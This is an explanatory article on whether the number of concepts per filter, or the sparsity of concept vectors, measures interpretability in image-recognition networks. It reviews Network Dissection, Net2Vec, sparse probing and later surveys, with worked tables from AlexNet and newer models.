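# Sparse concept vectors and the number of concepts per filter as a measure of interpretability

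## The claim and where it comes from

Concepts per filter is a proposed measure of how easily a person can understand the inner workings of an image-recognition network. A filter is one of the network's basic pattern detectors, and the measure counts the nameable things, such as dogs, wheels or stripes, that the filter helps to detect. Under this proposal, a filter with a low count is one that people can understand. The idea comes from concept-based explanation, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence in which researchers describe a network's internal activity in words people already use.

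### Filters, concepts and concept vectors

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each with many filters. A filter is a small block of learned weights. The network slides it across the layer's input, multiplies the weights at every position by the values underneath, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The sums, arranged by position, form the filter's activation map, which shows roughly where the pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that researchers in this area often use as a test case, has 256 filters in its fifth convolutional layer, so that layer turns every image into 256 maps. Papers also call a filter a "unit" or a "channel".

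The first layer works on raw pixels and each later layer on the maps from the layer before, so later filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared AlexNet's layers and found that colours and textures dominated the first two, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. Nobody assigns these roles to the filters. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's final answers correct, and researchers have to check afterwards whether a given filter has a meaning that people can name.

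A concept here is anything that ordinary language can describe and that a person can label in an image or a patch of it, which is roughly the definition in Schwalbe's review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). Testing filters against concepts requires images in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues assembled such a collection, Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), from five existing image sets. It contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

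| Category | Example | Concepts listed | Average images per concept | What carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | bedroom | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | dog | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | leg | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | wood | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | striped | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | green | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

One pixel can carry several labels. A black pixel on the left front leg of a cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The label is "leg" rather than "left front leg" because Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position. They kept only labels with at least ten images. The category column adds up to 1,376, not 1,197, and the 2017 paper does not explain the difference. The surplus of 179 seems to lie wholly among objects, parts, materials and colours, since later users of Broden report 682 distinct concepts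 in those four categories, compared with the 861 listed. Some words are probably counted twice, for instance as both an object and a part.

A concept vector links the labels to the filters. For a layer with K filters it is a list of K weights, one per filter, and it turns the K activation maps into a single map for the concept:

score for "dog" at a position = w₁ × (map 1 at that position) + w₂ × (map 2) + … + w_K × (map K)

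The detector marks "dog" wherever the score is high enough. A positive weight makes a filter's activity count as evidence for a dog, a negative weight makes it count against, and a zero leaves the filter out. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned such weights from Broden's labelled examples, after reducing each map to ones and zeros with a threshold. They point out that picking one filter as the dog detector is a special case in which the vector is one-hot, meaning it has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

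### Two claims that are easy to confuse

When stacked, a layer's concept vectors form a table with one row per concept and one column per filter. Two different claims about readability concern this table.

Claim (a) is that a concept vector is easier to read when it uses few filters. The relevant number is filters per concept, which is the count of non-zero entries in the concept's row.

Claim (b) is that a filter involved in few concepts is easier to interpret. The relevant number is concepts per filter, the count of non-zero entries in the filter's column.

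A layer can have sparse concept vectors without having few concepts per filter, and vice versa. Suppose eight concepts share four filters, and each concept uses exactly one filter. Every concept vector is as sparse as it can be, but each filter serves two concepts on average, and one might serve five. Suppose instead that a layer has eight filters and two concepts, where "dog" uses four of the filters and "car" uses the other four. Each filter serves only one concept, but nobody can find the dog detector by looking at a single filter's map.

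The number of filters per concept and the number of concepts per filter are related, which may be why the literature conflates them. Both count the same non-zero entries, so the number of concepts times the average filters per concept equals the number of filters times the average concepts per filter. For a fixed number of concepts and filters, sparser concept vectors therefore mean fewer concepts per filter on average. With 682 concepts and AlexNet's 256 filters, even one filter per concept gives an average of 2.7 concepts per filter, and eight filters per concept give 21. But this average puts no useful limit on how many concepts use any particular filter, and claim (b) is about particular filters.

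### The case for a short list

Both claims draw on the same ideal case, in which each variable in the layer matches exactly one concept that people can interpret. Bau and colleagues call this a local code, and the one-hot code is the standard example. In such a layer, an engineer could name every filter. One filter's map would show how strongly the network detects "wheel", and setting that map to zero would show what the network does without that concept, while leaving the layer's other concepts unchanged.

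Concept bottleneck models come close to this. Developers train one layer so that each unit predicts a chosen concept, and an expert can then overwrite a prediction and see how the final answer changes. Schwalbe also describes work on image-generating networks in which researchers matched single units to concepts and altered the units, which locally changed the meaning of the generated picture.

Claim (a) is also supported by an argument about effort. An auditor can check a dog detector built on five filters by looking at the images that activate each one, but this is impractical with 256 filters, some weighted positively and some negatively. The argument for claim (b) is about ambiguity. If a filter responds to both dogs and trucks, an auditor can't tell from a bright spot on its map which of them the network has detected. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating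 Class-specific Filters* (2020) makes the same complaint about output classes, describing filters shared among many classes as one of the main obstacles to interpreting these networks.

The number of concepts per filter would not matter if filters were arbitrary units. Earlier work had suggested that they were, because random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's fifth layer by replacing its 256 filters with random mixtures of them. They made the mixtures with a rotation, which keeps all the information, yet 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit afterwards. Single filters are therefore a better place to look for nameable concepts than random directions, at least in that layer.

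Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must be encoded by combinations of filters, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) contains a formal version of this argument, that a network cannot give independent concepts mutually perpendicular directions once the concepts outnumber its neurons. (A "grandmother cell" is neuroscience's name for a neuron devoted to one concept.) Bau and colleagues also expected codes to be partly non-local, and they scored single filters to find out how close a layer comes to a fully local code.

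The ideal also seems to be the wrong standard in some cases. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to sheep, horses and cows, which strictly count as three concepts. Fong and Vedaldi looked at the images and concluded that the filter appears to pick out the torsos of farm animals, a description most people would find clear. For claim (b), a high count means confusion only if the concepts are unrelated.

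Claim (a) is weak in a similar way, because people can learn something from a concept vector without reading its entries. The vector that Fong and Vedaldi learned for "dog" points in nearly the same direction as those for "cat" and "horse". Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "sky", although the match is weak (a cosine similarity of 0.17, where 1 would mean the same direction). These comparisons work on dense vectors as well as sparse ones.

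### How the wording changed on the way

Schwalbe brought the claims together in one sentence of a review, in a list of properties that researchers have considered useful in a concept detector. Citing Bau and colleagues, Schwalbe writes that sparsity of concept vectors is "postulated to increase interpretability". Schwalbe then credits them with measuring interpretability or entanglement by the number of concepts to which a filter contributes, and ends the sentence with the gloss "the more filters, the less interpretable".

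The gloss refers to the number of filters, as in claim (a), but the measure is the number of concepts per filter, as in claim (b). The gloss should have read "the more concepts". This looks like a slip, because Schwalbe distinguishes the two later in the review, crediting concepts per filter to Bau and colleagues and saying that Fong and Vedaldi inverted the idea by asking how many filters a concept needs.

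A larger problem is that the 2017 paper does not propose either number as its measure. Bau and colleagues score every filter against every Broden concept by how well its map overlaps the labelled regions, and they note that one filter may detect several concepts. They then keep only the top-ranked label for each filter, which discards the data needed to count concepts per filter. For each layer, they report the number of different concepts among those labels, which they call unique detectors, and a higher number is better.

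Two hypothetical layers of 256 filters show how much the two measures can differ. In the first, every filter detects only sky. This layer has one concept per filter, a perfect result on Schwalbe's account, but it has only one unique detector, so Bau and colleagues would rank it near the bottom. In the second, every filter has a different top label and also detects nine other concepts. This layer has 256 unique detectors, the most possible, but ten concepts per filter. Someone who cites *Network Dissection* as the source of the concepts-per-filter count and treats its published figures as values of that count will rank these layers backwards.

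Fong and Vedaldi found the best single filter for every concept, counted how many concepts each filter was best for, and plotted the distribution for each layer of AlexNet. They wanted to learn whether filters belong exclusively to one concept, and concluded that filters often do not. They did not offer the count as a score for interpretability. They also did not treat sparse vectors as more interpretable, although Schwalbe later credited them with this view. They measured how many filters a concept needs before its detector stops improving, but their stated training objective has no term that rewards zeros, and they argue that combinations of filters characterise a network's representation better than single filters do.

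"Postulated" is therefore the right verb. Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment between units and labelled concepts, so a filter that matches one concept well counts as interpretable by definition. No experiment in the 2017 paper compares how well people understand filters with few concepts and filters with many.

### What later surveys did with the claim

Two years later, Schwalbe co-wrote another survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), whose main text contains neither the sparsity claim nor the count. Lee and colleagues grant that a single neuron makes a concept easy to quantify, since one can read off its activation, but warn that this can be "overly simplistic". They call vectors with a weight for each neuron or filter the standard form, but consider even these too simple for large networks, where a concept may spread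 out, overlap with others or break into sub-concepts. If they are right, the number of non-zero weights in a vector describes the vector better than it describes the concept. Because they put the evaluation of methods outside their scope, the absence of the count is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about it.

Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recognise the pairing of one unit or filter with one concept as a type of explanation, which they call "node-concept association". Their discussion of models that represent each concept with a group of neurons instead of one comes close to claim (a). They report that the groups improve accuracy but reduce explainability, because the separate dimensions of a group have no symbolic meaning. This reasoning concerns models designed to use such groups and applies only partly to filters,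 because a filter in a short list may well have a meaning of its own.

Claim (b) has lasted better, usually without the number attached. Researchers now call a unit "monosemantic" if it responds to one concept and "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that polysemantic neurons make interpretation and localisation harder. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, says that monosemantic neurons are desirable because they are easier to map to features. It finds conflicting results on how they affect performance and leaves open whether developers should encourage them.

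Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most recent and most demanding restatement in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They hold that a neuron is straightforward to interpret if it responds to a single concept. A neuron for "blue", their example, must be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and altering it must push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Likewise, they count a neuron as polysemantic for two concepts only if intervening on it affects behaviour connected with both. Overlap with a labelled region or a non-zero weight in a concept vector is not enough to meet this standard, so a filter could take part in ten concepts on the older counts and far fewer on this one. Barez and colleagues treat polysemanticity mainly as a reason to look for units of analysis other than the neuron.

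Papers differ in what they credit to Bau and colleagues. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) cites them, among others, for the statement that filters typically correspond to more than one concept. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) more accurately describes their method, Network Dissection, as good at giving many units a single label each but not designed for units that match several concepts.

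The word "sparsity" has also acquired another meaning in the same field, and searches for recent support for claim (a) often turn up papers that use it. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) calls an explanation sparse if few concepts are enough to reach 90 per cent of the model's original score for an image, arguing that people struggle with explanations that contain many concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) introduces a similar average, the "Number of Contributing Concepts", and *Clarity* (2026) defines sparsity as the share of concepts that stay inactive on an example. All three measures concern the number of concepts per decision. A decision can rest on three concepts even if each one draws on every filter in the layer, so a good score on any of these measures is not evidence that the concept vectors are sparse or that the filters are selective.

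## Linking filters to concepts

Counting the concepts per filter requires a value for each pair of filter and concept. Researchers have two main ways to get these values. They can score each filter separately as a detector for each concept, or they can train one detector per concept and use the weight it gives each filter. Scores and weights measure different things, so the two methods can give different counts for the same network.

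### Scoring one filter at a time

Network Dissection treats each filter as a finished detector and measures how well it finds each concept. It requires no training. Bau and colleagues pass every Broden image through the network once and then take these steps for each filter:

1. Collect the filter's activations at every position in every image, and find the level that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. This level is the filter's threshold.
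2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between neighbouring values. The maps in AlexNet's fifth layer measure only 13 by 13.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with those labelled for a concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) for the whole dataset. This is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
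5. Call the filter a detector for the concept if its IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the dataset has only three images of 10,000 pixels each. The threshold then lets the filter mark about 150 of the 30,000 pixels.

| Image | Labelled "dog" | Marked by the filter | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 100 | 80 | 620 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 80 | 1,070 |

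The IoU is 80 / 1,070, or 0.075, which is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the filter counts as a dog detector even though none of its marked pixels fall on the second dog and a third of them are in an image with no dog. The cut-off is stricter than it looks, because the threshold leaves a filter with too few marked pixels to cover a large object. If all 150 marked pixels had fallen on dogs, the IoU would still have been only 150 / 1,000, or 0.15.

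The third image counts only if it carries a label for some other object, since Bau and colleagues leave out images with no label in the concept's category. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images containing the concept, which removes the third image and raises the score to 0.078. They also apply the threshold before enlarging the map, and they choose the best filter on one set of images and report its score on another.

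An IoU score pooled over a dataset can hide how often a filter misses its concept in individual images. When Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU image by image, the best single filter for a concept scored zero on many images that contained it, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* gives the example of filter 96 in AlexNet's fifth layer, which is the best filter for "train" even though the 26 images that activate it most strongly contain no trains.

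### Learning a weight for every filter

Net2Vec uses the same thresholds to turn each map into ones and zeros. Fong and Vedaldi take the weighted sum of these maps and apply the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

M = σ(w₁ × [filter 1 above threshold] + … + w_K × [filter K above threshold])

The detector marks a position if M is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose the vector for "dog" gives weights of 0.9 to a fur filter, 0.6 to a snout filter and −1.2 to a wheel filter. The detector marks a position where the fur and snout filters are active, because the sum is 1.5, but not one where the fur and wheel filters are active, because the sum is −0.3. A one-hot vector reproduces the single-filter detector.

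Fong and Vedaldi find the weights by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Most concepts cover a small part of the image, so a detector that marked nothing would be right about most pixels. They correct for this by weighting pixels according to the concept's average size:

loss = −average of [α × M × L + (1 − α) × (1 − M) × (1 − L)]

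L is 1 on labelled pixels and 0 on the rest, and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 5 per cent of an image on average, each dog pixel gets a weight of 0.95 and each background pixel 0.05, so the dog and the background have equal weight overall.

Fong and Vedaldi call this a cross-entropy loss, but their formula lacks the logarithms of the standard version. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade reuse it in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call it "pseudo-BCE" (BCE is binary cross-entropy) and point out that it is not convex. Training can get stuck in poor local minima, so the result can depend on the starting weights. They tested this by fitting a separate vector to each image. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, 96.6 per cent of the fits failed completely when all the weights started at one, compared with 1.2 per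 cent when they started at zero. Two people applying this method to the same network could therefore get different vectors and different counts.

### Detecting a concept anywhere in the image

To predict whether an image contains a concept, which is easier than outlining it, Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's activation map over all positions to get one number per filter. They multiply each number by a weight, sum the results, add a constant and use the sigmoid to turn the total into a probability. This classifier uses the activations without the 0.5 per cent threshold. Images with and without the concept appear equally often during training.

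The classifier needs only image-level labels, so it also works for scenes and textures, for which Broden has no outlines. Fong and Vedaldi trained classifiers for 1,189 concepts but trained segmentation detectors, which outline the concept, for only 682.

The two tasks also give different vectors for the same concept. The segmentation vector for "dog" resembles those for other animals, but the classification vector is closest to those for "muzzle" and "paw". Fong and Vedaldi suggest that classification vectors are more sensitive to context, because the vectors for outdoor and indoor animals form separate clusters. A filter for grass could get a weight for "cow" without responding to cows, which would increase its concept count.

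TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, is another widely used method with image-level labels. As Schwalbe describes it, TCAV trains a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between examples with the concept and examples without it. The input is the unaveraged activation maps, so the vector has a separate weight for each filter at each position. For AlexNet's fifth layer, that makes 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights instead of 256. The number of non-zero weights in a TCAV vector is therefore not a count of the filters it uses. Some later versions average the maps first, so their vectors have one weight per filter.

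### Making the vector sparse

None of these training procedures is designed to produce zero weights. Gradient descent usually leaves even a useless filter with a small non-zero weight, so the number of non-zero entries in an ordinary concept vector would simply equal the number of filters in the layer. Researchers therefore have to impose sparsity, mostly in one of two ways.

Fong and Vedaldi train a vector on all the filters, keep a fixed number, F, with the largest absolute weights, and train new weights for those alone. The retraining matters because the original weights were trained together. A filter may have had a large positive weight only because another filter with a negative weight offset its errors.

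The alternative is to charge for weights during training. Wang, Cui and Wang (2020), in *CHAIN*, choose the vector t that minimises

½ × Σ (t · a − z)² + λ × (|t₁| + … + |t_K|)

where a is the list of filter activations for a sample, z is 1 if the sample shows the concept and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all samples. The first term is the squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges each weight in proportion to its size, at a price λ that the researcher sets. In the simplest case, where the filters' activities are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops there. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.05 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. Filters that contribute little drop out entirely, and the rest lose some of their weight.

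Wang and colleagues used Broden's labels to apply this to ResNet-18, a convolutional network they had trained to recognise scenes. They assigned each kind of concept to a different depth, with colours in an early layer, then materials, parts and objects, and scenes at the output. A count of concepts per filter based on their vectors would include only concepts of the kind assigned to that filter's layer.

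The choice between the two methods affects the average number of concepts per filter. If every concept keeps F filters, the average does not depend on what the network has learned. With F = 16 and 682 concepts, it is always 43 for AlexNet's fifth layer. Only the distribution of concepts among the filters can differ between networks. An L1 penalty lets one concept use three filters and another use sixty, so the average depends on the network, but also on λ.

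### What sparsity cost in AlexNet

The best-known figures on how many filters a concept needs come from Fong and Vedaldi's 2018 experiments on AlexNet, a network from 2012. In its fifth layer, segmentation quality peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving by about 50 filters for most categories. It levelled off at around 15 for scenes, much sooner than for materials.

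The drop in score after these peaks comes from the training, not from how the network stores the concept. A detector with 128 filters can do anything that one with 8 can, by setting the other 120 weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi explain that with more weights to adjust, training became less stable and more likely to end in a poor solution. The peak at 8 is the best that their procedure achieved with their data, and a better procedure might have scored higher with more filters.

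The category averages also cover very different concepts, so the average of sixteen filters per object suits few individual objects. Fong and Vedaldi's supplement plots the results for 20 objects. Segmentation of "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more filters. For "bird" and "cow" it peaked at a small number of filters and then fell slightly, and for "tv monitor" it fell a lot. "Bottle" and "chair" scored badly throughout and got worse after the first filter, perhaps because their images came from more than one source dataset.

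For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi also compared a vector of learned weights over all filters with the best single filter. The table shows the share of concepts for which the vector did at least as well on new images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The segmentation figures seem to fall in later layers because some concepts are small or have few training images, rather than because those layers devote single filters to more concepts. Most of the concepts for which learned weights did worse than a single filter had only 10 to 100 training images, or were hard to outline on a 13-by-13 map because they covered less than 1 per cent of the image on average. In classification, 103 of the 133 concepts for which learned weights did worse in the fifth layer appeared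 in at most 20 training images. With so few examples, a detector with 256 adjustable weights tends to overfit, meaning that it learns chance features of the training images that do not recur in new ones.

For some concepts, combinations of filters scored much higher than single filters. They scored up to four times as high even for colours, which seem simple enough for one filter. Combining filters with learned weights improved on single filters by a factor of two to four in networks trained on human labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them, for instance by predicting the sound that goes with a video. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that networks trained without human labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

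The two ways of filling in the table agree to some extent. Filters with a higher IoU for a concept tended to have larger positive weights in its vector, and this correlation was statistically significant for 82 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer but only 47 per cent in the first. Even when the correlation across a layer is significant, many individual filters can have a high weight and a low IoU, or the reverse.

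### The same comparison on newer networks

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade repeated the comparison on six newer networks in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023, revised 2025). YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional networks. ViT and SWIN are transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. A transformer has no filters in the usual sense, but arranging the patches in their original positions turns each entry of the list into a map, so the same methods apply.

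They tested 19 kinds of object from the COCO image collection, all people, vehicles or animals. For each one, they compared a vector using every filter, a vector using 16 filters and a single filter. They chose 16 because it had worked best for objects in AlexNet. The table gives the average IoU in the last layer they tested in each network.

| Network | All filters | 16 filters | One filter |
|---|---|---|---|
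| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DETR | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SWIN | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The full vector scored highest in all 17 layers compared. In the last layers, 16 filters reached 58 to 67 per cent of its score in the convolutional networks, but only 43 to 47 per cent in the three networks with transformers. In ViT, 16 filters scored barely higher than one. Layer size can't fully explain the difference, since DETR's transformer has 256 channels, as many as AlexNet's fifth layer. The AlexNet result that 16 filters are enough for an object does not seem to generalize.

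Sparsity probably lowers the scores less than the table suggests, though. Fong and Vedaldi retrained the weights after choosing their filters, while Mikriukov and colleagues describe setting all the other weights to zero and mention no retraining. In an earlier layer of ViT, their 16-filter vectors scored 0.19 and single filters 0.22. That would be unlikely with retrained weights, because a combination of 16 filters can reproduce the output of any one of them. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from keeping weights that were trained together with the ones set to zero.

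The single-filter column also differs from Network Dissection's own scores. For a fair comparison, Mikriukov and colleagues took the sigmoid for all three methods and marked everything above ½. For a single filter, this marks every place where its activation is positive, instead of only the top 0.5 per cent. An IoU of 0.2 in this table therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.04 cut-off.

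Their main finding raises a problem for the idea that each concept has a fixed number of filters. When they fitted a separate vector to each image, the vectors for "car" fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars in the two object detectors. A single vector for "car" has to cover all of these groups, so it may need many filters even if each group needs few. The number of filters depends partly on how broadly people define the word.

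### Sparse probing

The most careful work on how many units a concept needs is on language models. Their units are neurons, each of which produces one number per token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a map. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from neuron activity, and a k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes for more than 100 properties, such as whether a text is in French, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They lowered k from 256 to 1 and recorded how accuracy changed.

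Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 256 units contains roughly 10²⁵ sets of 16, far too many to try. Most methods therefore rank units one by one, for instance by how much their average activity differs between texts with and without the property. Such a ranking can miss a good combination, and the probe then scores poorly because of the choice of units, not because of the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that provably finds the best set when k is small. For larger k, they removed neurons in stages, retraining the probe each time and dropping those with the smallest weights. Fong and Vedaldi's top-F method is similar but cuts the list in one step.

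The answers varied with the property. In early layers, several neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activity of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping combinations of neurons. In middle layers, single neurons seemed devoted to properties such as French text or code in the Go programming language.

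A neuron that detects a concept well may still have little effect on the model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French-detecting neuron at zero in each of two models, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8 per cent in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) and by 0.2 per cent in the largest (about 524,000).

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but there were many exceptions. Parts of speech needed about the same number at every size, and some simple properties of the text needed fewer in the smallest models. One possible reason is that a large model can split a broad property into narrower ones. It might have separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code where a small model has one neuron for capital letters. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the large model, even though each has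 a clearer meaning than the small model's one neuron, which is the opposite of what one would expect from claim (a).

When a probe needs several units, each unit may have a clear meaning of its own. Alternatively, each may respond to unrelated concepts and identify the target concept only in combination with the others, as with "social security". Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the first case with a living female footballer, which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. The number of units can be the same in both cases, so a researcher has to look at what else each unit responds to in order to tell them apart.

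A low number also needs careful interpretation. If two neurons carry the same information, the sparsest probe needs only one of them, so a zero weight does not show that a neuron is unrelated to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and probing again to find the duplicates.

Researchers have applied the same limit to concept vectors in image models. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) tested sparse vectors, with at most k non-zero entries, on two concepts: snakes and a pattern in which fine detail borders coarse detail. The sparse vectors detected both to some extent, but much less accurately than full ones. They also seemed to detect something slightly different, since for snakes, the training images that most influenced the sparse vectors were not the ones that most influenced the full vector.

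Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly examines how many units a concept needs after a sparse autoencoder has replaced the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of a much larger set of learned features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests these features with sparse probing. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) allows a probe only the best one or five features, on six image datasets and 113 language tasks. The limit is now part of the test, so a method does well if five features are enough.

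*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures how many of an autoencoder's neurons are needed to pick out a concept. Among autoencoders with a similar number of active neurons per input, wider ones tended to need fewer neurons per concept (the correlation was −0.68 on a set of images and −0.40 on Yelp reviews). The paper combines neurons by intersection, so a combination is active only where all of its members are. Adding a neuron can therefore remove false alarms but also lose real examples. It can't add examples that the others missed, as it could in a weighted sum. The paper's numbers are not comparable with Fong and Vedaldi's F.

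All these methods start from a concept and look for units. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) starts from a single neuron instead and learns a short weighted list of concepts that predicts its activity. The length of that list gives a number of concepts per unit without training a detector for any concept. The method also covers the neuron's weaker responses, which Network Dissection discards because it keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

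## Counting the concepts per filter

Each pair of filter and concept has one score or weight, so a layer's results fit in a table with C rows, one for each concept, and K columns, one for each filter. Counting requires a rule for when a filter takes part in a concept. For Network Dissection's scores, the usual rule is an IoU above 0.04, and for sparse concept vectors it is a non-zero weight. Entries that meet the rule become 1 and the rest become 0. The sum of a row is then the number of filters per concept, and the sum of a column is the number of concepts per filter.

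The table below shows invented IoU scores for two layers, A and B, with four filters each. Scores above 0.04 count as 1.

| Concept | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| cat | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| wheel | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
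| grass | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Concepts per filter | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In layer A, every concept has two filters, and each filter detects two concepts on average. In layer B, every filter detects exactly one concept, but none detects cats or wheels.

### Why sparse vectors do not keep the count low

The row sums and the column sums count the same 1s, which ties the two averages together:

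mean concepts per filter = C × mean filters per concept / K

Layer A has 4 × 2 / 4 = 2 concepts per filter. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters and 682 concepts, so using 16 filters per concept gives 682 × 16 / 256 ≈ 42.6 concepts per filter.

A vector that uses 16 of 256 filters is sparse, since 94 per cent of its entries are zero. But if all 682 vectors are that sparse, the average filter still takes part in almost 43 concepts. Claim (a) can therefore hold for every concept in a layer while claim (b) fails for most of the layer's filters. At 16 filters per concept, the average would fall to one concept per filter only if a researcher tested 16 concepts on this layer, or all 682 on a layer with 10,912 filters.

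If every concept uses at least one filter, the average number of concepts per filter is at least C / K, whatever the network has learned.

### How often each filter is the best one

Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was best for, which in effect puts a single 1 in each row of the table. For segmentation, the best filter for a concept was the one with the highest IoU on the training images. For classification, it was the one with the largest absolute weight in the concept vector. That weight can be negative, in which case the filter's activity counts against the concept.

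With one filter per concept, the average number of concepts per filter is C / K by construction, so the counts are informative only about how unevenly the filters share the concepts. The table combines the averages with the numbers of heavily used filters that Fong and Vedaldi list in their supplement.

| AlexNet layer | Filters | Average, segmentation | Best for 20 or more | Average, classification | Best for 30 or more |
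|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10.7 | 10 | 18.6 | 13 |
| 2 | 192 | 3.6 | 2 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 3 | 384 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |

In the main paper they summarise the first row as around 15 per cent of filters for both tasks, but the supplement's lists give 16 per cent for segmentation and 20 per cent for classification.

The first layer stands out partly because it has only 64 filters. Twenty concepts is less than twice the average per filter in that layer, but more than seven times the average in the fifth. The small number of filters doesn't fully explain the result, because if each of the 682 concepts were assigned to one of the 64 filters at random, we would expect fewer than one filter to reach 20 concepts, and ten did.

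A filter can be the best one for a concept and still detect it poorly. Filter 21 in the first layer was best for 44 concepts, including red, taillights, people, sofas and forklifts, but its IoU on new images exceeds 0.04 for only six of them. Its IoU is 0.016 for "person" and rounds to zero for "forklift". The first layer probably has no useful forklift detector, but this way of counting assigns each concept a best filter anyway. The most heavily used filter in the fifth layer was best for 22 concepts, and its IoU also exceeds 0.04 for six: videos, bookcases, pantries, magazines, cases and bulletin boards. Those six suggest that the filter detects shelves and boards packed with small items, which is a fairly clear meaning for a filter with such a high count.

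The classification counts are noisier still. One filter in the fifth layer was the best filter for more than 100 concepts, including ski resorts, stripes and eyebrows. Its accuracy on new images ranged from zero to 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Fong and Vedaldi warn that many concepts, especially scenes, have so few examples that a single filter can easily score 100 per cent.

### Filters with a count of zero

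In every layer, a substantial share of AlexNet's filters were never the best for any concept, except in the first layer on the segmentation task. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that these filters are probably not involved in detecting highly discriminative features, whereas they would be the most interpretable filters in the network if a lower count meant a more interpretable filter. Several quite different kinds of filter can have a count of zero.

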